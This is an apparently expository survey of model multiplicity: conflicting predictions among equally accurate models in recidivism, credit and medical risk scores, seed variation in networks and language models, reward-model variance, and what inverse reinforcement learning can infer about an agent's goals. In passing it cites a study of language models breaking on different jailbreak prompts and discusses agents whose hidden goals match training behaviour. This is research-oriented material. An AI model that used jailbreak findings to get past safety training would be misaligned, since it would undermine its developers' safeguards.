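Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found that good models mostly agreed. They examined RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending, and obtained data on 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. With researchers at the Catalan justice department, they wrote a program that applies the legal rules for recidivism. Their labels therefore record returns to prison for crimes committed after release, whereas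 the COMPAS labels record arrests.

Each of their models is a scoring system that adds up whole-number weights. The weights cannot be negative, so a worse value on any risk factor never lowers a person's score. The researchers first searched for an accurate model, then looked among models within one percentage point of its accuracy for those with the smallest differences in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Ten repetitions produced a pool of 78 models, which they tested on 1,881 people released in 2019.

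Two models drawn at random from the pool gave the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people, even though the weights they gave to many of the features varied widely. Most conflicting predictions were for people whose scores were close to the cut-off.

To put the 91% in context, Singh and Castillo derived the lowest average agreement that a pool can have. If r out of K models misclassify a person, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. The average number of disagreements is highest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over people. For a large pool with an average error rate of L, the lowest possible agreement is therefore close to

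1 − 2L(1 − L).

The search for fairer models began with models that were wrong on about 35% of the test cases. Agreement among 78 models with that error rate could be as low as 54%. Agreement in the experiment was much higher, which means that the models tended to misclassify the same people.

The 91% is consistent with the 44% from COMPAS because it is an average over pairs of models that a search found, whereas the 44% counts everyone for whom any conflicting linear classifier exists. The closest counterpart to ambiguity in the Catalan study is the 30% of people for whom the 78 models disagreed, which is a lower bound because those models are only a sample of the acceptable ones. Singh and Castillo leave open whether some other acceptable model could reverse a particular person's prediction. They suggest that their additional requirements on fairness and the direction of each risk factor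 may have reduced conflict by excluding many models.

### Conflicting risk scores

Many institutions use risk scores instead of yes/no predictions, and comparing only yes/no predictions can hide conflicts between scores. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) gives an example in which two models perform almost equally well and make identical yes/no predictions, but one gives a person a risk of 9.3% and the other a risk of 40%. Comparing yes/no predictions can also exaggerate small differences, since a cut-off at 50% turns scores of 49% and 51% into opposite predictions.

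Watson-Daniels and colleagues define a person's viable prediction range as the lowest and highest risk that any near-optimal model assigns. They then adapt ambiguity and discrepancy by counting a conflict only if the risk differs from the baseline's by at least a chosen amount. For logistic regression, with a tolerance of 1% on the training loss and a minimum difference of 20 percentage points, they found:

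| Predicted outcome | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Apnoea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest (COMPAS) | 51.4% | 5.4% |

For apnoea, nearly every patient's predicted risk could change by 20 points under some near-optimal model, but no single near-optimal model would change the predictions for more than 1.2% of patients by that much. Reporting only the 1.2% figure, the discrepancy, would make the predictions look more stable than they are.

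In the predictions of rearrest, ambiguity was 98% for Hispanic people, 49% for white people and 39% for African Americans. Marx and colleagues found the reverse order for the last two groups in predictions of violent crime, so the group most affected depends on the outcome and on what counts as a conflict. Experiments with artificial data suggest one reason for such differences. When a minority followed a different statistical pattern from the majority, near-optimal models gave conflicting predictions more often for the minority.

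### Rashomon capacity

Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, measure how widely the scores for one person vary, using a quantity from information theory. Suppose someone picks a near-optimal model at random and then draws a label using the probabilities that this model gives for the person. The more the models' scores differ, the more the label reveals about which model produced it. The largest amount of information that the label can provide, over all ways of weighting the models, is

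C = max_w min_q E_w[D(h(x) ‖ q)].

Here w is the set of weights, E_w is the weighted average over models h, and q is a set of label probabilities at the centre of the scores. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one set of probabilities is from another. The Rashomon capacity is 2^C. It ranges from 1, if all the models give the same score, to the number of possible labels.

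If one model is certain of a yes and another is certain of a no, you can tell from the label which model produced it. That is one bit of information, so the capacity is 2, meaning that two labels are in full conflict. If the models give scores of 49% and 51%, the label carries only 0.0003 bits of information about which model produced it, and the capacity is almost exactly 1.

Hsu and Calmon use two small sets of models to show that capacity differs from the size of a Rashomon set. Three models with scores of 45%, 50% and 60% yield 0.016 bits, while two models with scores of 85% and 10% yield 0.46 bits. The smaller set therefore has the larger capacity, about 1.4 compared with 1.01. The example also shows that the scale is hard to interpret, since two scores 75 percentage points apart yield less than half a bit.

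A person's Rashomon capacity depends on no more models than there are labels, however large the Rashomon set is. For yes/no predictions, the models with the lowest and highest scores for that person are enough, so the viable prediction range determines the capacity.

Hsu and Calmon searched for such models among neural networks by adjusting a trained network's weights to push one person's score as far as possible in each direction without exceeding the allowed loss. This method found larger differences in scores than training 100 networks from different random starting weights. It can still miss more extreme models, so it too gives only a lower bound on how much the scores can differ.

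### Does the choice of model wrong anyone?

Black, Raghavan and Barocas argue that a lender cannot justify rejecting an applicant by pointing to its model's accuracy if an equally accurate model would have accepted the applicant. That justification assumes that a single model is the most accurate. They distinguish an arbitrary choice, which people make without thought and perhaps without knowing that there is a choice, from a random one, which they deliberately leave to chance. In their view, a lender that deploys the first accurate model it finds has chosen arbitrarily and owes the applicant a better reason.

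Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, deny that an isolated arbitrary decision wrongs the person it affects. An algorithm follows rules, so its decisions are not arbitrary in the sense of being unconstrained. They argue that the most plausible complaint against a lender is that its method serves the lender's aims badly, but lenders have no duty to applicants to pursue profit efficiently. When an arbitrary decision does wrong someone, it is because of some other fault, such as racial discrimination or a broken promise about the selection criteria.

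Creel and Hellman reach a different conclusion when many employers or lenders rely on the same algorithm, or on different algorithms trained on the same data. A flaw that would have kept someone out of one job can then keep that person out of most jobs in a sector. Exclusion on this scale needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule does not provide one. Creel and Hellman therefore recommend making decisions less uniform, which they consider more important than making each decision less arbitrary.

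Black and colleagues reply that American credit laws seem designed to protect people from careless decisions, even when those people could apply to another lender. They cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores from three credit bureaux that differed by at least 50 points. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale regard this as evidence of arbitrary assessment. Creel and Hellman see a benefit in the variation, because someone rejected on one score may be accepted on another.

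The strength of the applicant's complaint also depends on which models count as alternatives. If every possible rule is allowed, then for each person there is a rule that reverses only that person's prediction. Reversing one prediction in a dataset of 5,000 people changes the error rate by only 0.02 percentage points, so with a tolerance of one percentage point the ambiguity would be 100%. Every rejected applicant could then point to an almost equally accurate model that would have accepted them, but that model might differ only by making an exception for them.

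The COMPAS result is stronger evidence of a problem because a linear classifier is less able to fit exceptions. But the alternative models could still be up to one percentage point less accurate than the baseline. Marx and colleagues justify including them by arguing that a model with slightly more training errors may do better on new cases.

### Ways to respond to conflicting models

Black, Raghavan and Barocas propose that developers write down and justify their criteria for an acceptable model. For a loan model, these might be an accuracy above 95%, the use of only recent banking data, and similar true positive rates across groups. Such criteria narrow the choice but may leave more than one model. When Marx and colleagues selected COMPAS models for the smallest difference in accuracy between African Americans and other people, 102 models were within 1% of the best.

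The law may come to require some criteria. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that because equally good models almost always exist, companies that use algorithms in housing, employment and credit should have to search for less discriminatory ones. A company whose model had discriminatory effects would have to show that it had searched reasonably. This would address disparities between groups, but a person rejected by the less discriminatory model could still point to another model that would have accepted them.

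Combining models by majority vote gives each person the prediction that most of the acceptable models make. Black, Raghavan and Barocas recommend this for governments, which have a special duty to be consistent. Among private firms it could make the problem of scale worse, because the same people would be rejected everywhere if every firm used the same majority vote. The combined model is also harder to explain than a single scoring system and can take a lot of computation to run.

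An institution could instead abstain whenever near-optimal models conflict and refer those cases to a human expert. Watson-Daniels and colleagues point out that the abstention rate would then equal the ambiguity. With their settings for COMPAS, experts would have to decide 51.4% of cases.

Creel and Hellman prefer to draw a model at random for each decision. They imagine 1,000 applicants, ten of whom are qualified. One model misses only Alice among the ten, and an equally accurate model misses only Juan. If every employer used the first model, Alice would never get an interview. Random draws give both a chance without reducing accuracy.

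The benefit of drawing models independently grows with the number of employers. Suppose 30% of the near-optimal models would accept a certain applicant, and ten employers are hiring. If they all use one randomly chosen model, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 70%. If each employer draws its own model independently, the chance is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. For hiring and lending, Black, Raghavan and Barocas favour having each firm draw one model and apply it to everyone. They consider a new draw for every case more suitable for frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as which advertisement to show.

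In *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021) also pick a model at random for each decision, but they choose the probabilities so that groups have equal error rates among the people on whom the models conflict. Predictions on which all the models agree stay the same. They attribute errors in those predictions to unavoidable noise, provided that the model class is flexible enough. If it is not, the models can all make the same avoidable mistakes.

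Random draws cannot help people whom every near-optimal model rates badly. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the Rashomon set did not provide the promised benefits in a case study of healthcare allocation. They attribute this partly to structural biases that led all the equally good models to rate some qualified people as risky.

For prison decisions, Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk score that any model in the pool assigns, based on the legal principle of resolving doubt in favour of the defendant. Compared with models chosen for accuracy alone, this policy reduced the false positive rate in the 2019 test from 43% to 28%, but raised the false negative rate from 17% to 31%. Overall accuracy rose from about 65% to 71%, largely because 71% of the people in the test did not reoffend. Balanced accuracy hardly changed, from 70.0%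 to 70.6%, so the policy mainly replaced false positives with false negatives.

The policy's effect also depends on how thoroughly the developers search for models. Adding a model to the pool can lower a person's score but never raise it. If the pool contained the complete Rashomon set, the policy would classify a person as low risk if even one acceptable model did.

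## Retraining experiments with neural networks

Neural networks have continuous weights, so nobody can list all the near-optimal networks. In a few simpler continuous classes, a formula describes the whole Rashomon set. For ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, the set is an ellipsoid around the best solution. But a neural network's loss can have many separate low regions, and no known method maps them all.

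Researchers study an empirical Rashomon set, which contains only the near-optimal networks they have found. According to *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026), the most common way to build one is to train a network from new random starting weights, reject it if its performance is outside the tolerance, and repeat until there are enough networks. Any such sample gives only a lower bound on conflict among near-optimal networks, so if two methods use the same tolerance, the one that finds more conflict is better.

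### Ways to sample near-optimal networks

The simplest method is to change the random seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) did this with networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. Networks trained from different starting weights disagreed far more than snapshots taken at different points in one run. Two such networks usually lie in separate basins, meaning that both have a low loss but the loss rises along the straight line between their weights. New seeds can therefore reach distant parts of the Rashomon set, but only the parts where ordinary training ends.

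Dropout is cheaper because it reuses one trained network. Each sample switches off a random selection of weights, or multiplies the weights by random numbers close to 1, and makes predictions with the result. The dropout rate p controls how much the loss rises. For a linear model with uncorrelated features scaled to unit length, the expected rise in squared error is

p(1 − p) × (sum of squared weights),

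compared with a model whose weights are all smaller by the fraction p. A rate of 1% thus adds about 1% of the sum of squared weights. By choosing a low enough rate, an analyst can keep most samples within the tolerance.

*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) compares dropout with retraining on six financial and medical datasets, using networks with one layer of 1,000 neurons. Dropout produced each model 29 to 306 times faster and usually found more conflicting predictions among models within the same loss tolerance. On two of the datasets, ambiguity was close to zero among the retrained networks but high among the dropout samples. One likely reason is that retraining minimises the loss, whereas dropout raises it and so reaches models near the edge of the tolerance.

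Fort and colleagues had found the opposite with image networks. Dropout samples made predictions close to those of the original network, as did networks made by randomly changing its weights by amounts based on how they varied late in training. Retraining from new seeds gave a better combination of accuracy and disagreement, and its advantage grew with harder problems and more powerful networks. The dropout paper acknowledges that in very large model classes, dropout may explore only the neighbourhood of one network and do worse than retraining. It suggests training a few networks from different seeds and then applying dropout to each.

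Ambiguity measured with dropout also depends on the number of networks sampled, so the figure means little without that number. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, took a network trained to imitate another model and sampled 5,000 variants of it at each of ten dropout rates. When the task was to predict whether people had moved home, ambiguity was between 40% and 100% at the lowest rates, while discrepancy was close to zero. Small random changes can produce this pattern. If each variant changed an independent random 0.1% of predictions, more than 99% of people would get a different prediction from at least one of the 5,000.

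Hsu and Calmon's targeted search, which adjusts a network's weights to push one person's score as far as possible, found more conflict between models on the financial and medical data than the random changes produced by dropout or retraining. But it took roughly 1,100 to 5,300 times as long per model as dropout on the four datasets with timings. It also starts from one trained network, so it may miss low-loss regions far from that network.

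Other searches look for models that rely on different features. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024) describes a search that gradually raises the tolerance to the chosen limit and records the models it reaches. In *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, Li, Barnard and Deng (2026) developed a similar sampler that can start from any reference model. On one artificial and five real datasets, it found a range of feature importance at least comparable to that found by exhaustive methods such as TreeFARMS, with up to about 100 times fewer models. A small, varied sample like this can show how much explanations differ, but not how common each one is.

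### Equal on held-out data, different after a shift

The conflicts described so far occurred mostly on data similar to the training data. Two older studies retrained networks many times and tested them on unusual inputs.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned (further trained) 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The copies differed only in the starting weights of their final layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples of the same kind.

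The researchers then used sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The copies, which shared training data and pretrained weights, performed reasonably consistently in five of the six main categories of test sentence, but their accuracy on pairs that swapped the subject and object in this way ranged from 0% to 66%.

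Despite their similar scores, the copies also disagreed on ordinary examples. Two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average, but on 28% of the 9,815 examples, some copies were right and others were wrong.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later study by Juneja and colleagues, which found that the copies that did relatively well on the swapped sentences and those that failed lie in separate basins. Copies trained with different seeds therefore ended up in at least two regions of the Rashomon set, even though they all started from the same pretrained model.

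In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied the same problem across many applications. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models are the members of the Rashomon set that the procedure can reach, except that performance is measured on held-out data.

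Underspecification differs from failures caused by training data that favour the wrong rule. In some images of skin, for example, doctors had drawn ink marks around growths they considered cancerous. The most accurate model for those images has to use the marks, so every retrained copy should fail in a similar way when the marks are absent. If copies fail in different ways, the training data did not determine the failure.

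D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average duration of an infection D. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of ten days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of two days. But in the model, infections peak at about 30% of the population in the first case and 4.5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data, its forecast depended on the starting value of D.

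Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, were trained with different random seeds, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier, were fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of accuracy across copies, in percent.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
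| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on distorted ones, so choosing the copy with the best held-out score would not reliably have picked one that did well on distorted images.

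Two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on the labels of 51% of objects in unusual settings, compared with 25% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object. Part of this increase is probably due to lower accuracy, which leaves more room for disagreement. Accuracy on distorted images also varied between copies, which is clearer evidence that they had learned different rules.

D'Amour and colleagues also pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. In one test, they measured how strongly the models associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between these associations and United States employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, though the models performed similarly on the task itself. The pretraining seed contributed to this variation and also affected results on the kind of test that McCoy and colleagues had used. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies shared one pretraining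 run, so their results probably understate how much BERT can vary.

### Which random choices matter

A new seed usually changes several random choices at once. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* reports experiments on pools of 100 networks in which only one of these choices varied: the starting weights, the order of the examples, or the neurons that dropout switched off during training. In a fourth kind of pool, all three varied. The experiments covered three tabular and two image datasets, with tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points below the accuracy of the best network in the pool.

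On the tabular data, changing the starting weights usually produced the fewest near-optimal networks but the most conflict among them. Accuracy varied more when the starting weights changed, so fewer networks came close to the best one. On a dataset of spoken letters, for example, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 to 1.2 for either of the other changes. Varying all three choices together gave results similar to varying the starting weights alone.

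The researchers also took pairs of networks that made the same prediction and compared the features that most influenced it. On the tabular data, these features generally overlapped least when the starting weights differed. Two networks can therefore make the same prediction for different reasons, though such measures of influence do not prove that their internal workings differ.

The three random choices had more similar effects on the image data. Near-optimal networks disagreed on up to about half of the test photographs in CIFAR-10, the ten-category dataset that Fort and colleagues had used. They typically disagreed on less than 20% of the pictures of clothing.

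In the pools that varied only the order of the examples or only dropout, all 100 networks had the same starting weights, so their greater agreement could partly reflect that one starting point. Repeating the experiment from several other starting points would show how much. The tabular and image experiments also used different types of network, so they cannot show whether the data or the network caused the difference in results.

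Small pools of networks give unreliable estimates of the share of near-optimal models. Estimates from ten networks typically differed by 14 percentage points from the share in the full pool of 100.

### Seeds in language models and reward models

Pretraining a large language model is expensive, so studies that vary the random seed usually involve a few runs or small models. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training progressed very consistently across the runs, with some outliers.

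Training can follow a consistent course across seeds and still produce models that make different predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far apart the predictions from different seeds were at each stage of training. The predictions converged sharply early on, then diverged sharply. Later they slowly converged again, faster in larger models and not at all in the smaller ones. The models agreed more about frequent words and grammatical words than about rarer words and those that carry most of the meaning.

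Starting weights dominated the variation on the tabular data, but they do not in language models. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), researchers trained a 300-million-parameter model five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both would give about 0.0105. Either change alone produced nearly as much variation as both together, although five runs per condition give only a rough estimate.

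Differences in test scores can exaggerate the effect of the seed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports results for two sizes of BERT, each fine-tuned 1,000 times. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but only an estimated 0.21 would remain with unlimited test data, because most of the variation came from chance differences on particular test cases. For the larger model, an estimated 2.08 of the 2.24 points would remain. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), another fine-tuning project, the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling variation that error bars usually show.

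Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how disagreement changes with model size. Many of their comparisons were between models that differed only in their seed, while others involved larger differences in training. They divided the avoidable part of the models' average loss into two:

average loss − unavoidable loss = (average loss − combined loss) + (combined loss − unavoidable loss).

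The combined loss is the loss after pooling the models' predictions. The first term on the right comes from disagreement, so pooling removes it. The second comes from errors that pooling cannot correct, including those all the models share.

Disagreement fell roughly in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ was between 0.12 and 0.20 for the public models. Making a model ten times larger therefore reduces disagreement by 24% to 37%. The second term of the avoidable loss fell faster, so disagreement makes up more of that loss in larger models. Disagreement was higher on specialised material such as chess games and computer-checked proofs.

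Models that shared more of their training before separating disagreed less. This fits earlier research, described in *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), which found that runs separated after a certain point early in training end up in the same basin, even when they continue with different data orders. The BERT copies show that this does not always happen. Still, models fine-tuned from one pretrained model will usually cover less of the Rashomon set than separately pretrained models would. This difference can affect safety. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that a model's pretraining run has much more influence than its pretraining data on which manipulative prompts overcome its safety training.

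Reward models also vary between runs. A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers can use the scores as the training reward. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), researchers trained ten reward models in the same way on top of one small language model, whose weights stayed fixed. The ten gave substantially different scores to the same responses. The researchers ruled out the possibility that the models differed only by a constant added to every score, which would not change any preference. Reward models built on separately pretrained language models would probably differ more.

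### What agreement among seeds can show

If two near-optimal networks give conflicting predictions, the training data are compatible with both. Agreement between retrained networks is weaker evidence that the data support only one prediction, because all the runs share a training procedure that may reach only one region of the Rashomon set.

McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on artificial data designed to fit two rules equally well. Copies of some types consistently learned the same rule, while copies of other types split between the two. Because the data fitted both rules, agreement among copies of one type could not mean that the data excluded the other rule.

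Agreement does show what a procedure tends to produce. If each independent run has a probability q of giving a different result, the chance that n runs all miss it is

(1 − q)^n.

After 100 runs that all agree, q is below 3% with 95% confidence. After ten, it could still be as high as 26%. The limit applies only to the procedure that the runs repeat. Fine-tuning one pretrained model 100 times samples the randomness of fine-tuning but includes only one pretraining run.

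A low q also does not mean that few near-optimal models behave differently. In the experiments with decision trees, resampling missed almost all of the good trees on several datasets. Retraining with ordinary seeds can likewise miss networks that fit the training data but generalise badly, although researchers have produced such networks by training for that outcome. To look for alternatives, a developer has to change the procedure, for example by using another architecture, pretraining again or searching directly for a near-optimal network that disagrees. If the search fails, there may still be an alternative that the method could not reach.

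## Proofs about the rewards and goals compatible with training

Retraining can show which behaviours a procedure tends to produce, but agents that behave identically in training can still have different goals. In small environments, researchers can work out exactly which goals are consistent with an agent's behaviour. Most of the proofs come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

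### Two definitions of a compatible goal

A goal can be compatible with training in two different senses:

- The trained agent's actions are optimal for the goal.
- An agent that pursued the goal perfectly would earn within ε of the best possible training reward.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, introduced a graded measure of the first kind of fit. Let J_g(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns under goal g. If the agent follows π, the measure is

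J_g(best policy for g) − J_g(π).

It is zero exactly when the agent's behaviour is optimal for g. Swapping the roles of the goal and the training reward R gives a measure for the second definition:

J_R(best policy for R) − J_R(best policy for g).

Lazzati and colleagues imagine someone who can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup and chooses the muffin. Suppose this is a trained agent whose training reward was 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and 0 for the soup, and that ε is 0.02. The table compares four possible goals.

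| Goal's reward for muffin, cake, soup | Is the muffin optimal for the goal? | Training reward from pursuing the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | Yes | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | No | 0.99 |
| 1, 0, 1 | Yes, tied with the soup | 1 or 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | No | 0 |

An agent that cared only about cake would have done almost perfectly in training, so that goal meets the second definition. It fails the first because the trained agent eats the muffin. The goal that values muffin and soup equally meets the first definition but not the second, because an agent with that goal might choose the soup and earn nothing. If training goes badly and the trained agent eats the soup, the goal "eat soup" also meets only the first definition, because it describes the agent's behavior perfectly but earns no training reward.

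Most of the theorems use the first definition, which requires knowing what the trained agent does. The second needs only the environment and the training reward, so a developer could in principle apply it before training. On the original coin levels, "get the coin" and "go right" meet both definitions.

### When a reward function makes behaviour optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads to each next state with a known probability. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of a reward by γ for each step of delay.

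Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition as follows. A policy π is optimal for a list of state rewards R if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states when the agent follows π, P_a contains the probabilities when it takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the value of each state, which is the reward there plus the discounted rewards that follow under π. The condition therefore means that in every state, the average value of the next state is at least as high when the agent follows π as when it takes any other action.

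In a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right, an agent starts in cell 3, and the episode ends when it reaches either end. The reward is 10 at the right end, 5 at the left end and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. If the agent always goes right, cell 4 is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and cell 2 is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 because it is three steps from the right end. Going right from cell 3 therefore meets the condition. Going right from cell 2 also meets it, since cell 3 is worth 8.1 and the left end is worth 5.

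A reward of zero in every state always satisfies the condition, because all states then have the same value and every policy is optimal. The same is true of any constant reward c if episodes never end, since every state then has the value c/(1 − γ). Amin and Singh point out that no amount of observed behaviour can rule out a constant reward.

### Changing the reward without changing the best behaviour

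Much less trivial changes can also leave the optimal behaviour the same. In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described a technique called potential-based shaping in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is zero for states that end the episode. The new reward for moving from s to s′ by action a is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

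We can check this numerically. If cell 3 of the corridor has a potential of 2, cell 2 has 10 and every other cell has 0, the reward for the first move left becomes 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, and the reward for the second becomes 5 + 0 − 10 = −5.

| Route from cell 3 | Original rewards | Original total | Shaped rewards | Shaped total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 0, then 10 | 9 | −2, then 10 | 7 |
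| Left, left | 0, then 5 | 4.5 | 7, then −5 | 2.5 |

The totals discount the second reward by a factor of 0.9. Both totals fall by 2, the potential of the starting cell, so going right is still better by 4.5. The total for any other route also falls by 2, because entering a cell adds its discounted potential and leaving it subtracts the same amount, so only the starting cell's potential remains.

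The best behaviour is the same under the shaped rewards as before. But the shaped rewards give 7 for entering cell 2 and −2 for the first move right, so a reader might think the agent was supposed to enter cell 2. Two reward functions can therefore look like quite different goals even when exactly the same behaviour is optimal under both.

Shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, as does multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that any other kind of change may alter the optimal policies unless one assumes more about the environment. In a single known environment, many other changes also preserve them. In the corridor, for example, raising the left end's reward from 5 to 6 doesn't change the optimal policy.

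### The feasible reward set

The feasible reward set contains all reward functions under which the observed behaviour is optimal. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a recipe that produces every member. Choose any value V for each state at each step, and any penalty A of zero or more for each action the agent never takes. The reward for taking action a in state s is then

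r(s, a) = V(s) − (expected V of the next state) − A(s, a),

where A is zero for the actions the agent does take. The published formula has a plus sign before the expected value. This is probably a misprint, since a state's value is the immediate reward plus the value of what follows.

If V is zero everywhere, the recipe gives a reward of zero for whatever the agent does and a penalty for anything else. Any behaviour is therefore optimal for the goal of behaving in exactly that way. Such a goal doesn't explain the behaviour, and it can't be used to predict what the agent will do in states where nobody has seen it act.

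The set also contains every mixture of its members, so if it contains two different reward functions, it contains infinitely many. For example, if the same behaviour is optimal for "get the coin" and for "go right", it is also optimal for a goal that gives 60% of the weight to the coin and 40% to the right end. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the set as a polytope, a shape with flat faces, once the rewards are scaled to be non-negative and add up to one.

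An observer usually sees only the states the agent visits. In the corridor these are cells 3, 4 and 5, so the observer doesn't know what the agent would do in cell 2. Suppose the right end is worth 10 to the agent and the left end is worth an unknown amount L. Two moves left would earn 0.9L and two moves right earn 9, so going right is optimal as long as L is at most 10. If the observer also knew that the agent would turn back in cell 2, L could be at most 8.1.

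The reward in an unvisited state can thus take many values, but if the agent could reach that state and doesn't, the rewards cannot make going there the better choice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) proves a general version of this result.

Learning the feasible set from samples of behaviour can take very many observations. In one of Lazzati and colleagues' proofs, the agent faces many separate situations, each with the same two actions. Every goal in the class gives the first action the same reward θ in every situation and the second action no reward. Any θ from 0 to 1 is feasible if the agent always takes the first action, but only θ = 0 is feasible if it takes the second action in even one situation. The observer therefore has to check every situation, as the teacher did in Goldman and Kearns's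 class of rules with single exceptions.

The graded measure avoids this problem. With 1,000 equally likely situations and θ = 1, one exception loses the agent only 0.001 on average, so the goal still fits almost perfectly. Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm takes one proposed reward function at a time and checks whether this loss is below a threshold. In environments with a suitable linear structure, the number of samples it needs does not grow with the number of states. The algorithm can check any particular goal a developer has in mind, although no program can list every member of an infinite set.

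### What each kind of data can never settle

A reward function is partially identifiable if even unlimited data of a given kind can only narrow it down to a set of possible reward functions. Skalse and colleagues worked out this set for several kinds of data. In the table, a transition is a move from one state to the next, and a trajectory is a sequence of transitions.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What they leave open |
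|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The choice probabilities of a noisily rational agent | Shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action |
| The exact total reward of every complete trajectory | Shaping with a potential of zero in the starting states, and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
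| Noisy comparisons of parts of trajectories | The rewards of impossible transitions |

A noisily rational agent takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones. "Moving reward between outcomes" means changing the rewards for an action's possible outcomes without changing the average reward. If an action leads to two states with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 6 are equivalent to rewards of 0 and 10.

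Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfectly consistent ones because how often a person picks each option shows how strong the preference is. In the standard model, a person picks the better of two trajectories 73% of the time if their total rewards differ by 1, and 88% of the time if they differ by 2. A person who never made mistakes would pick the better one every time in both cases, so an observer would learn only which trajectory is better, not by how much. The advantage of noisy comparisons depends on knowing the exact form of the noise and having unlimited data.

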